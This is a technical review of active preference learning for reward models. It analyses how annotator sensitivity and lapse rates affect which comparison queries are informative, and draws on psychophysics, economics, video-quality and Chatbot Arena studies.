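The table shows how much information one answer gives about each unknown when the other two are known. The annotator has β = 1, and ℓ = 0.1 in all but one column.

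| Reward gap Δ | About Δ | About β | About β if ℓ = 0 | About ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.197 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.269 | 0.420 | 1.09 |
| 2.4 | 0.043 | 0.248 | 0.439 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.065 | 0.283 | 3.76 |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.089 | 5.00 |

The unknowns have different units, so values can be compared only within a column. After n answers, the standard error is about 1/√(n × information per answer). A hundred answers to near-ties estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.22, compared with 10 for a hundred answers at a gap of 6. For the lapse rate ℓ, the standard error after a hundred answers is 0.045 at a gap of 6 and 0.40 at a gap of 0.5.

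For β = 1, a comparison gives the most information about β when the gap is about 2.4 without lapses, or about 2.0 with ℓ = 0.1. Lapses at that rate also lower the maximum information by 39%. The best gap shrinks because errors at larger gaps are more likely to be coin flips, which carry no information about β. For other sensitivities, the best gaps are these values divided by β. A learner that does not know the gaps can instead choose comparisons that the annotator answers correctly about 92% of the time without lapses, or 84% with ℓ = 0.1.

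### Near-ties between very different options

Robotics researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a robot's speed and its distance from people. If w is the vector of weights and ψ is the difference between the two options' features, the reward gap is Δ = w·ψ. The information about w is then the information about Δ times the matrix ψψᵀ.

A near-tie is useful when the options differ a lot in ways that roughly cancel out, such as when one route is much faster but passes much closer to a person. Doubling both differences keeps the tie and quadruples the information about how the annotator trades speed for distance. Two identical options also tie, but their feature difference ψ is zero, so the answer gives no information about w.

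Early on, when the learner knows little about the annotator's true weights, a comparison whose answer it can't predict will probably still be easy for the annotator. Most plausible weights make one option clearly better, but they disagree about which one. As its estimates improve, the learner can find pairs that are nearly tied under the true weights, and its questions become harder.

### Volume removal and information gain

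An older criterion, volume removal, doesn't distinguish useful ties from useless ones. After an answer, the learner multiplies the probability of each reward function by the probability that function gives the answer. Before rescaling, these products sum to the probability the learner gave the answer in advance, and the volume removed is 1 minus that sum. With two options, if the learner predicts A with probability P̄, the expected volume removed is 2P̄(1 − P̄), which is largest when P̄ is 50%.

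Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that a pair of identical options maximises this criterion. They say the criterion works in practice because it is hard to optimise, so search algorithms often stop at some other query that happens to be informative.

They propose maximising the information gain about the reward weights instead, in the same form that Bak and Pillow use:

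h(P̄) − average of h(P).

Here P is the probability of choosing A under one reward function, the average is taken over the posterior, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a binary answer. The second term penalises queries on which the annotator would be inconsistent.

For example, suppose one reward function puts A ahead by some gap, another puts B ahead by the same gap, and the two are equally probable. With β = 1, the scores are:

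| Gap under either reward function | Volume removed | Information gain, ℓ = 0 | Information gain, ℓ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 bits | 0.37 bits |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.98 bits | 0.70 bits |

Volume removal is indifferent between all four queries, while information gain strongly favours the one that the annotator can answer reliably.

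Easy queries of this kind are good for learning rewards but don't replace attention checks. Both have large gaps, but to recognise a mistake on an attention check, the learner must be able to predict the right answer. In the example, each answer has a probability of 50% whatever the lapse rate, so the answer alone gives no information about ℓ.

### Did people find the questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated tasks: an abstract dynamical system, a self-driving car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. They drew 100 random reward functions and let each algorithm choose from 500,000 possible queries. Information gain recovered the reward weights faster in every task. It also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than random selection.

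An "About Equal" option reduced wrong answers further. With this option, identical pairs also no longer maximized the volume removal objective, but learning was still faster with information gain.

They then tested real people, 15 on the driving and tossing simulations and 12 on a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 queries from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced them. In all three tasks, participants rated the information-gain queries as significantly easier. In the two simulations, they also said significantly less often for these queries that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred behaviour optimised for the reward learned from information-gain queries.

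This is good evidence against volume removal, but weaker evidence about annotator errors. The simulated people followed the same choice model as the learner, with no lapses, and the user study had no random-selection condition.

### Obvious decisions reveal little

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They study yes-or-no decisions made without all the facts, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so an observer can estimate c from the probability at which the doctor starts treating.

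They prove that, to be within ε of c with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 74 decisions locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. With a tenth as many cases near the threshold, this takes about 740. If the diagnosis is always certain, no number of decisions is enough, because every doctor treats the sick patients and sends the healthy ones home.

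Laidlaw and Russell's obvious decisions are useless because people would all decide the same way, whatever their preferences. This does not conflict with Bıyık and colleagues, because people with different preferences would confidently give different answers to the easy questions in reward learning, which makes those questions useful.

Lapses are a bigger problem for Laidlaw and Russell's result. Their estimator looks for a threshold consistent with every decision, and a single careless mistake on an obvious case can leave no such threshold. Someone with a lapse rate of ℓ = 0.1 would make about four wrong decisions out of 74. Laidlaw and Russell analyse people who ignore some of the evidence, but they reject random errors as unrealistic because a doctor would not randomly leave obvious heart attacks untreated. That seems reasonable for emergency doctors but not for annotators paid per click.

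### Choosing with the wrong sensitivity or lapse rate

Information gain depends on the assumed β and ℓ, so mistakes about them change which query looks best. For example, suppose the learner can ask one of two questions:

- A *subtle* question, where the two options are 1.25 apart and either is equally likely to be better.
- A *confirming* question, where the options are 6 apart and the learner is 95% sure which is better.

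The annotator's true parameters are β = 1 and ℓ = 0.1. The table gives the information gain the learner would calculate under different assumptions.

| Assumed values | Subtle question | Confirming question | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, ℓ = 0.1 (correct) | 0.19 bits | 0.16 bits | Subtle |
| β = 1, ℓ = 0 | 0.23 bits | 0.27 bits | Confirming |
| β = 3, ℓ = 0.1 | 0.63 bits | 0.17 bits | Subtle |
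| β = 0.3, ℓ = 0.1 | 0.02 bits | 0.07 bits | Confirming |

A learner that ignores lapses overvalues questions that check what it already believes, because it treats an unexpected answer as almost conclusive. After one such answer, it goes from 95% confidence in one option to about 95% confidence in the other. With the correct lapse rate, it would end up at roughly 50:50. Even when the learner's initial belief is right, this annotator gives the unexpected answer about one time in 19.

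If the assumed β is too high, the learner greatly overestimates how informative subtle questions are. It treats each answer as 13-to-1 evidence when it should count as only 3 to 1. If β is too low, the learner avoids questions that the annotator could answer usefully.

Bak and Pillow found the same kind of problem in their simulations of perception, where ignoring a high lapse rate made adaptive selection worse than random. Yet algorithms for pairwise comparisons often fix the noise and lapse parameters. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) sets the observer's noise to 1 in all its experiments and has no lapse rate. To save computation, its algorithm, ASAP, rarely calculates the information gain for pairs with an obvious winner. This is sensible if all annotators are attentive, but those pairs are the ones that could reveal inattention.

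### A joint learner for reward, sensitivity and lapses

The alternative is to estimate all three together, and published systems come close to doing this. In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues learn the reward weights together with unknown parameters of the human model, and suggest β as one of them. In their experiment, they learned a different parameter, the smallest difference a person can perceive. Even when the learner had to estimate this parameter, it learned faster from simulated people who had an "About Equal" option than from those who didn't. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) describes a software library that lets users specify which human-model parameters to learn.

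Bak and Pillow's model has weights on known features and a lapse rate. With two options, it has the same form as the choice model with a linear reward. For a single annotator, the length of the fitted weight vector is the sensitivity and its direction gives the trade-offs between features, so their algorithm would need little change to learn preferences.

The following learner combines these parts. It is an illustration, not a system that anyone has tested in this form.

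1. Fix the length of w at 1, so that β has a definite scale, and choose priors for w, β and ℓ. The prior for ℓ should be wide enough for paid annotators. Zhao and colleagues draw the lapse shortfall λ from between 0 and 0.06 in their psychometric task, which would rule out anyone who guesses on more than 12% of queries.
2. Draw perhaps 1,000 combinations (w, β, ℓ) from the posterior.
3. For each candidate query, calculate P = ℓ/2 + (1 − ℓ)σ(βw·ψ) for every combination, and average the results to get P̄.
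4. To learn about all three unknowns, score the query by h(P̄) minus the average of h(P).
5. To learn about the reward alone, first average P over the plausible values of β and ℓ for each w. Then score the query by h(P̄) minus the average entropy of these averaged probabilities.
6. Ask the query with the highest score, add the answer to the data and draw new combinations. Stop when the best score no longer justifies the cost of a query.

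Redrawing from the full posterior lets the learner reweight old answers. If an annotator starts failing attention checks, the estimate of their lapse rate ℓ rises and their earlier answers count for less.

Including lapses makes the posterior harder to sample. To speed up sampling, Biyik and colleagues approximate the choice probabilities with a log-concave function, which gives the posterior a single peak if the prior is also log-concave. The lapse model isn't log-concave, since the learner can explain a surprising answer either by changing the reward or by treating the answer as a lapse. The posterior may then have several peaks, and a sampler can get stuck at one. Bak and Pillow warn that a Gaussian approximation to the posterior may also be less accurate when the model includes lapses.

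### When the learner would ask an attention check

Step 5 is the psi-marginal approach, which treats β and ℓ as nuisance parameters. Bıyık and colleagues derive a different score for learning the reward alone. It measures how much the answer would reveal about w if the human-model parameters were known, averaged over the possible values of those parameters. The two scores treat attention checks very differently.

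Suppose a new annotator is equally likely to be fully attentive or to click at random on everything, and all gaps are so large that an attentive annotator never errs. The learner can ask an open question, on which two equally probable reward functions predict opposite answers, or an attention check with a known right answer. The information gains in bits are:

| What the score measures | Open question first | Check first | Check after one open answer |
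|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, averaging over ℓ | 0.19 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Reward, as if ℓ were known | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward and ℓ together | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

A score that treats the lapse rate ℓ as known never gives an attention check any value, so it is a poor choice for a learner that doesn't know whether its annotators are paying attention. If the score instead averages over ℓ, a check has no value at first but gains some once there is an earlier answer whose reliability it can help to judge.

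If the annotator doesn't remember their first answer, repeating the open question would be exactly as useful as the check in this example, because contradicting oneself is as clear a sign of random clicking as failing a check. But learners that select queries in batches to save time, such as the one by Biyik and colleagues, avoid similar queries within a batch. This makes the batch more informative about the reward but removes repeats that could reveal lapses.

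A check provides much less information about the reward at realistic lapse rates. If ℓ is either 0 or 0.2 and the gap is 6, a check after one open answer provides only about 0.0015 bits. A learner that chooses queries only to learn about the reward will rarely ask for a check, so a developer who also wants to judge the annotator should make ℓ a target, as Huang and colleagues did.

A learner that targets everything may use queries on details that nobody needs. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out that many different weights produce the same behaviour. Their method chooses the query expected to make two random draws from the posterior agree best on something the designer cares about, such as how they rank possible behaviours. It outperformed information gain by up to 85% at learning rewards that transfer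 to new settings.

Ellis and colleagues' method could also simplify the joint learner, though they didn't test this. If the measure of agreement compares only the reward functions, the learner can draw w, β and ℓ together and skip the inner average in step 5. It would still choose comparisons that are informative about lapses when that helped it learn the reward.

### An easy query may not be easy

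An attention check only works if the learner is right about the answer. Suppose the learner assigns 98% probability to A being better by 6 and 2% to B being better by 6. Across many such queries, an attentive annotator with β = 1 would disagree with the learner about 2.2% of the time. Counting every disagreement as an annotator error would suggest that the annotator guesses on more than 4% of queries, although most of the disagreements occur because the learner is wrong.

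The joint learner partly avoids this problem by calculating the gap under every plausible reward function. A check scores well for ℓ only if nearly all of these functions agree on the winner. The learner can find such pairs by looking for cases where one option is better on every feature whose direction is already clear, such as a route that is faster, smoother and further from people. It then doesn't need to know how the annotator trades those features off. But if the model omits a feature that matters to the annotator, all the plausible reward functions can be wrong together.

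### Early lapses can mislead later choices

Later answers gradually outweigh an early lapse when queries are chosen at random, but with active selection the lapse also affects which queries come next. In the earlier example, two equally probable reward functions put opposite options ahead by 6. If a lapse produces the wrong answer to the first query, a learner that assumes no lapses will favour the wrong function by about 400 to 1. The expected information from repeating the query is then 0.02 bits, compared with 0.98 bits the first time, so the learner will probably ask a different one. If its model includes a lapse rate of ℓ = 0.1, the expected information from a repeat is 0.17 bits, and the learner is much more likely to repeat the query and find the mistake.

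Adaptive exams have a similar problem. They choose each question based on the student's answers so far, so an able student who slips early gets easier questions. In *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, Rulison and Loken (2009) found that early mistakes by able students could make the test considerably underestimate their ability, even after 45 questions. Lucky guesses by weak students caused much less bias.

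Their remedy was a model with four parameters per question that caps the probability of a correct answer below 100%, which allows for even the best students occasionally missing an easy question. This cap plays the same role as the lapse shortfall λ. Together with a less informative prior, the model reduced the bias and let the ability estimates recover faster. It slightly outperformed starting with less discriminating questions, on which a single mistake counts for less.

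*The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* reports that a later study by Liao and colleagues (2012) found similar results, and that research on the model had stalled for about 25 years, perhaps because of early criticism. The evidence comes from tests with known question difficulties, but early lapses should matter at least as much to a preference learner, because it uses the same answers to decide which questions are easy.

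### Looking one step ahead

Like psi, all of these learners choose greedily, considering only the next query or batch. Finding the best complete sequence is computationally intractable, but Bıyık and colleagues prove that a modestly longer greedy sequence gathers almost as much information as the best one.

Their proof depends on diminishing returns, meaning that asking one query can't make another more valuable. This holds if the score covers every unknown, but fails if the target is the reward alone and the lapse rate is unknown, since a check's value can rise from 0 to 0.07 bits after one open answer. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover step 5 of the joint learner.

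In that example, the order doesn't change the total, so a greedy learner can ask the check later. The delay matters more when early lapses have already directed a long series of queries towards the wrong part of the reward. With unfamiliar annotators, asking a few checks at the start, whatever their immediate score, seems an easy precaution.

### Attention to individual features

A single β assumes that an annotator attends equally well to every feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own sensitivity on each query. The log-odds of choosing A become

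Σ βₖwₖψₖ, summing over features k,

so a feature with βₖ = 0 has no effect on the choice. Answers alone can't identify sensitivities this flexible, so Merker and colleagues set them by assumption, and try to make the assumption true by telling people where to look.

In one approach, a robot first learns from demonstrations and works out which features the person neglected while teaching. It keeps its beliefs about the well-taught features, discards those about the neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Information gain then favours queries about the neglected features. The robot can also ask the person to focus on those features, in which case it sets β to zero for all the others.

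In simulations of a robot arm carrying objects, the revised prior improved the reward of the chosen behaviour by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. Explanations helped less consistently. With one neglected feature, they helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers didn't indicate how to balance that feature against the others.

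In a study with 12 people, the prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward after ten queries, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the experimenters gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when the diagnosis is wrong. It also didn't measure whether participants ignored the other features, as the model assumes. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. Directing attention to only one side of a trade-off would also defeat the purpose of a comparison meant to reveal it.

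## How well does joint estimation work with real people?

Nobody seems to have tested the joint learner from the previous section, but several experiments have estimated some of the same quantities from people's answers. They estimated thresholds and preferences fairly well after 20 to a few hundred trials. Their estimates of one person's sensitivity or lapse rate were much less reliable, and the largest study of preferences did not model lapses.

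### Four listeners, with and without added lapses

In *Comparing adaptive procedures for estimating the psychometric function*, Shen (2013) tested three procedures on four people with normal hearing. The procedures were a staircase, a version of psi that treated the lapse shortfall λ as unknown, and updated maximum likelihood (UML). On each trial, the listener heard four half-second bursts of noise and judged whether the second or third contained a brief silence. The computer then showed the right answer. After at least two hours of practice, each listener completed two runs of 200 trials with each procedure. Shen fitted the final curves to every run with the same software, so the results compare the procedures only in how they chose trials.

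Nobody knows a real listener's true parameters, so Shen used the fit to each listener's 1,200 pooled trials as the reference. Shen called an estimate poor if it missed the reference value by more than half. One listener also did 300 trials at fixed stimulus strengths, and the threshold and slope from those trials were close to the reference values.

In a second experiment, the computer replaced a random quarter of the listeners' answers with coin flips. This raised the lapse rate, ℓ, from 6–24% to roughly 30–40%. At these higher rates, even 1,200 pooled trials sometimes gave extremely wide confidence intervals, so Shen calculated the new reference values from the first experiment. The table shows the number of poor estimates among the eight runs for each procedure.

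| Poor estimates out of 8 | Staircase | Psi with lapses | UML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, normal answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope, normal answers | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| λ, normal answers | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Threshold, a quarter random | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Slope, a quarter random | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| λ, a quarter random | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With normal answers, 11 of the 24 estimates of λ were poor. The criterion is strict when lapses are rare, because at a true λ of 0.03 an error of 0.02 is enough to fail. It is easier to meet when λ is large, and only three estimates failed after Shen added random answers. But the estimates of the slope, β, got worse, with 15 of 24 poor instead of 9. This suggests that sensitivity, which β measures, is hard to estimate for annotators who often lapse.

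In the worst run, which used a staircase, the fit confused lapses with noise, attributing nearly all of one listener's lapses to poor hearing. The listener had an expected threshold of about 2 milliseconds and an expected λ of 0.21, but the fit gave a threshold of 10 milliseconds, less than a fifth of the expected slope, and a λ of only 0.01.

The staircase did well in the first experiment partly because it ran as four short tracks, each starting with a very easy silence of 56 milliseconds, so it happened to include plenty of easy trials. When errors became frequent, they kept returning the staircase to easy trials, and for the listener in the example it rarely reached the part of the curve that reveals the slope.

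Shen recommends UML when lapse rates are high or unknown. In the second experiment, the staircase produced 12 poor estimates, psi six and UML four. The evidence favours UML over the staircase, although five of the staircase's poor estimates came from one listener. The difference between UML and psi is too small to mean much with four people.

### Sixteen attention checks per session

Attention checks measure lapses more directly, but a short session has room for only a few. In *Psychophysics with children*, Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018) tested 19 adults and 70 children aged 6 to 9. Participants saw two patterns of moving dots and judged which moved faster. One pattern always moved at 1.5 degrees per second. In the attention checks the other moved at 8, so the difference was easy to see. Each participant did three sessions, one with constant stimuli, one with a staircase and one with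 QUEST. Each session had 16 checks among 64 or 80 ordinary trials.

About half the participants (52%) made no errors on the checks, and most of the others made one or two. Manning and colleagues double the error rate to get the lapse rate, so one error in 16 checks gives an estimate of 12.5%, two give 25%, and no estimate in between is possible. The statistical uncertainty is even larger than these steps. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals, which assume that only guesses cause errors on checks.

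| Errors in 16 checks | Estimated ℓ | 95% interval for ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–41% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.3–60% |
| 2 | 25% | 3–77% |

So a child could have scored perfectly while guessing on a third of trials, or made two errors while almost fully attentive. Even a perfect score on all 48 checks from the three sessions would be consistent with a lapse rate of up to about 15%.

After each session, Manning and colleagues also fitted λ to all the answers. The fitted values correlated with errors on the checks at 0.56 to 0.70. This is weak validation, because the fits included the checks. The fits also capped λ at 0.1, a lapse rate of 20%, so they could not reproduce the estimate for anyone who made two errors.

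The checks were more useful for comparing groups. The youngest children made significantly more errors than the older children, who made more than the adults. To see whether lapses could explain the children's higher thresholds, the researchers simulated an observer with a fixed threshold of 0.97 degrees per second. Raising the lapse rate from 0 to 25% increased the fitted threshold by between 0.18 and 0.26 degrees per second. The real difference between the youngest children and the adults was about 0.8, so lapses probably explain only around a quarter of it. At higher lapse rates, the threshold estimate depended heavily on the method used. With ℓ = 0.4, QUEST's own estimate was 2.57 degrees per second higher than the estimate from a curve fitted to the same trials.

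The threshold analysis left out 19 of the 89 participants, mostly because a fitted threshold fell outside the range of speeds tested. Those left out included seven of the study's 19 adults. The trials were too easy for many adults, which shows that a test with plenty of easy trials can still have too few hard ones.

### Twenty questions about money

*Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018) used adaptive questions to measure preferences in an online survey of 2,000 US adults. Its method, Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE), chooses each question to maximize expected information gain, as psi does. Ten questions offered a choice between a sure amount of money and a 50:50 lottery. Ten more offered a smaller payment sooner or a larger one later, to measure delay discounting, which is how much less people value a reward they have to wait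 for. Some of the choices counted for real money.

Chapman and colleagues used the answers to estimate each person's risk aversion, loss aversion, patience and "choice consistency", µ. The chance of choosing the more valuable option is σ(µ × the difference in value), so µ is the same as the sensitivity β. The model has no lapse term, so careless clicking also lowers the estimate of µ. Chapman and colleagues say that researchers can swap in other models of mistakes, so a lapse term could be added.

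The first test of accuracy used data from earlier experiments, in which 120 students had answered the same 140 questions. DOSE chose the order in which to use each student's answers. After 20 questions, its estimates of risk and loss aversion differed by 12% on average from the estimates based on all 140 answers, compared with 21–22% for a random order. A random order took about 50 questions to reach the same accuracy.

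They then simulated 10,000 people. After 20 questions, DOSE's estimates of risk and loss aversion were off by 15% on average, while the standard methods they tried were off by at least 35%. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, a later paper on the method, also reports that DOSE is about twice as accurate as established methods in simulations. The 10,000 simulated people made mistakes according to the formula DOSE assumes, and none lapsed. The simulation is therefore good evidence that adaptive questions work well when the model is right, but it doesn't test how well they work with inattentive people.

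About six months later, 1,465 of the participants took the survey again. The estimates from the two surveys correlated at 0.45 for risk aversion, 0.40 for loss aversion and 0.47 for patience. The correlation for µ was only 0.22. If consistency were a fixed trait and the errors in the two surveys were independent, only 22% of the variation in estimated µ would reflect real differences between people. But attentiveness may change over six months, and Chapman and colleagues say they designed the questions mainly to measure the other quantities. They suggest letting DOSE repeat questions to measure µ better.

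Differences in µ between people also don't quite measure differences in how reliably they choose, because the units of µ depend on ρ. A gain of x dollars has value x^ρ, where ρ differs between people. Someone with ρ = 1 and µ = 1 would choose $10 over $5 about 99% of the time, but someone with ρ = 0.5 and the same µ would do so only about 72% of the time.

Even so, µ was useful beyond the questions used to estimate it. The survey also measured risk aversion with price lists, in which people compare one lottery with a series of rising sure amounts. Across the whole sample, this measure had almost no correlation with cognitive ability (−0.04). The correlation was clearly negative among people with above-median µ and close to zero among the rest. Selecting people by response time did not reveal this relationship. A noisy estimate of sensitivity can evidently separate the more careful half of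 a large group from the rest, but it would be a poor basis for judging one person.

### Comparing video clips

Experiments on video quality are closer to annotators' work. *Adaptive Paired-Comparison Method for Subjective Video Quality Assessment on Mobile Devices* (Storrs, Van Leuven and colleagues, 2018) reports a study at Twitter in which people saw two versions of a ten-second clip on a phone and chose the one that looked better. One version had the quality under test, such as a low resolution. The other came from a scale of 50 quality levels, which the researchers had spaced using earlier judgements from 22 people. An algorithm chose the level with the largest information gain. Each of the 30 trials for a given test quality used a different clip.

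The algorithm assumed a fixed slope while choosing trials. Afterwards, Storrs and colleagues fitted a curve with a free midpoint, slope and upper and lower limits to each person's answers, but used only the midpoint, the level at which the two versions looked equally good. The midpoint was very reproducible. When people judged identical videos in two sessions on separate days, the difference between sessions had an effect size of 0.06, compared with 0.89 for ordinary five-point ratings.

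Ten of the 92 curves could not be fitted because the answers discriminated too poorly between quality levels. Leaving those people out is reasonable when measuring videos, but they are the most important people to measure when checking annotators, and 30 trials were not enough to do so.

### A sixfold range in sensitivity

The best data on how much it would matter if a learner gave everyone the same β come from an experiment with tilted bars by Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), which Xing reanalysed. The 25 participants' slopes span a sixfold range, and chance can explain little of it because each participant made about 1,270 choices. The pooled answers have a slope of 1.14. The table shows the accuracy that these slopes imply at the smallest and largest nonzero gaps.

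| Slope | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (least sensitive person) | 61% | 79% |
| 1.14 (pooled answers) | 76% | 97% |
| 2.70 (most sensitive person) | 94% | over 99.9% |

A learner that used the pooled slope for everyone would badly overestimate some people's sensitivity and underestimate others'. When two options are nearly tied, the information an answer gives about the gap between them is proportional to β², so one answer from the most sensitive person is about as informative as 36 from the least sensitive.

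Xing's fit has no lapse term, so lapses could explain some of this range, but probably not all of it. A person with the pooled slope would have to guess on about 37% of trials to fall to 79% accuracy at the largest gap, and their accuracy at a gap of 1 would still be about 66% rather than 61%. Fitting a lapse rate for each participant would show how much of the range reflects real differences in sensitivity, and there should be enough answers to do this.

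### What carries over to judging AI outputs

The warnings probably apply to annotators better than the numbers do. The intervals for 16 attention checks are calculated from the number of errors, so they would be just as wide for annotators. There is also no obvious reason why response noise and lapses would be easier to separate when people judge chatbot replies than when they judge bursts of noise. But a slope measured in decibels or degrees can't be used to estimate an annotator's β, and children's lapse rates don't predict those of paid adults well.

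Time is one obstacle. A trial in Shen's experiment lasted a few seconds. If reading and comparing two long replies takes five minutes, 200 comparisons take almost 17 hours. Annotators also don't usually get feedback after each trial, as Shen's participants did, because nobody knows the right answer to most queries.

Unknown gaps are a more fundamental obstacle, since errors in the estimated gaps also flatten the choice curve. Suppose the true gaps vary around the learner's estimates with a standard deviation of 1. An annotator with β = 1 will then appear to have a β of about 0.85, and one with β = 2 a β of about 1.25. The learner would underestimate β by more for the more sensitive annotator, so the twofold difference between them would look about 1.5-fold.

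Having few repeated queries matters less. Storrs and colleagues got reproducible midpoints from clips that each appeared only once per test quality, because they could set the quality of the comparison version. A developer could try something similar by adding one, two or five errors to a good reply. The developer would then know the order of the versions' quality but not the size of the gaps between them, and people might disagree about which errors matter.

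Votes on real AI outputs suggest that the plain Bradley–Terry model is too simple. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' replies. The best-fitting set of rewards left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds between pairs of models unexplained. Sampling noise alone would leave about 2.5% unexplained on average, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The misfit is small, though, and could come from varying sensitivity, lapses, or the pooling of different people and prompts.

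### No direct test with reward-model annotators

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to adaptively estimate both sensitivity and lapse rates in people whose answers train reward models, but recent work covers parts of the problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator with a constant lapse rate. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between inferring the true preferences from conflicting answers and updating each annotator's estimated reliability. It represents reliability as probabilities of right and wrong answers rather than as a slope and a lapse rate.

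For active querying, Liu and colleagues' survey describes giving each annotator a separate β and choosing the comparison and the annotator together. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) chooses queries for neural reward models, but its main experiments use simulated annotators who always pick the option with the higher reward. It also tests the method with crowdsourced human answers, and leaves adapting it to multiple annotators to future work.

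Shen's second experiment offers an easy way to start filling this gap. A developer could replace a random quarter of an annotator's answers with coin flips as they arrive, and let the learner choose its next queries based on the altered answers. If the annotator's own lapse rate is 10%, the estimate of ℓ should rise to about 32.5%, while the estimate of β should stay the same. If the estimate of β falls instead, the learner is misattributing lapses to noise.

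## Is a wrong answer to an easy comparison always a lapse of attention?

The lapse model attributes nearly all errors on easy queries to coin flips, and assumes the flips are independent and equally likely on every query. Those assumptions held for the errors Shen added, because a computer generated them. People may also get an easy query wrong because the important difference is hard to notice, careful reading isn't worth the effort, they have stopped paying attention for a while, or they prefer the other option. These causes leave different patterns in the answers, so a developer can test for them.

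### A large gap can be hard to notice

Xing distinguishes two kinds of hard comparison. In one, the two replies are about equally good. In the other, one reply is much better, but finding out why takes work, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. Answers to both are split near 50–50, so a Bradley–Terry model assigns both a small reward gap. Adding a constant lapse rate doesn't help tell them apart, because it allows for the same share of random answers on every query.

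Xing motivates this with rational inattention, a theory in which people weigh how much information to gather against the effort of gathering it. If each unit of information about a query takes effort κ, the sensitivity for that query is β = 1/κ. Here Δ is the gap the annotator would find after considering everything relevant. As before, a default tendency, such as a liking for confident prose, can also sway the choice.

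When β is very low, collecting more answers is an expensive remedy. Xing proves that, with no default, finding the better option with an error probability of at most α takes at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (βΔ)²

answers. With a gap of 6 and β = 1, a single answer is right 99.8% of the time. If the difference is so well hidden that β is 1/60, the minimum for 95% reliability is 324 answers. Active querying can't make up for this unless it also changes how much attention people pay to the difference.

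Hidden differences between replies cause errors on particular queries, whoever answers them. Suppose 10% of answers to ten supposedly easy queries are wrong. Lapses would put the error rate near 10% on each query, but a single hidden flaw could produce 50% errors on one query and under 6% on the others. A hidden flaw can even turn the majority against the better reply, whereas lapses that amount to coin flips can't take its share of answers below 50%. For example, if βΔ is 0.5 and the worse reply's style adds 1.5 to its log-odds, 27% of answers will favour the better reply.

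A wrong answer to an easy comparison may reflect genuine disagreement or a flaw that was hard to see. To tell which, a developer could point out the flaw or allow more time. If people then change their answers, the flaw was probably hard to see.

### The Chatbot Arena test

The Chatbot Arena votes described earlier offer some evidence that sensitivity varies, because no single set of rewards fully explained them. The unexplained part of the variation, or *cyclic share*, was 4.2%, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). Xing excluded pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, as well as ties, which made up 31% of the original 57,477 votes.

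The excess is suggestive, but its significance depends on how the data are analyzed. It remained significant when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair from 100 to 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). But counting each tie as half a win for both models raised the p-value to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant when Xing also included sparsely compared pairs.

The excess was largest for coding prompts (8.1%, against 4.5% expected from noise, p = 0.088), smaller for creative writing and absent for mathematics. Xing thinks this order fits the attention account because coding replies are hard to evaluate. But mathematical replies can be hard to check too, so the order supports that account only weakly. Xing also warns that pooling votes from different people and prompts can by itself create cyclic patterns, that the platform chose which models to pair, and that the test doesn't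 establish limited attention as the cause.

A constant lapse rate is unlikely to cause the excess, although it produces some cyclic variation. For three evenly spaced models whose widest observed log-odds are 1.8, about the largest in these data, a lapse rate of ℓ = 0.1 would produce a cyclic share of only about 0.1%. If the excess is real, something probably varies between pairs, prompts or people.

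### Paying attention may not be worth the effort

In the model of *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, nobody flips coins. A person chooses how the probability p(t) of picking option A should depend on the stimulus t, so as to maximise

∫ [u(t)p(t) − c·p′(t)²/(p(t)(1 − p(t)))] dt.

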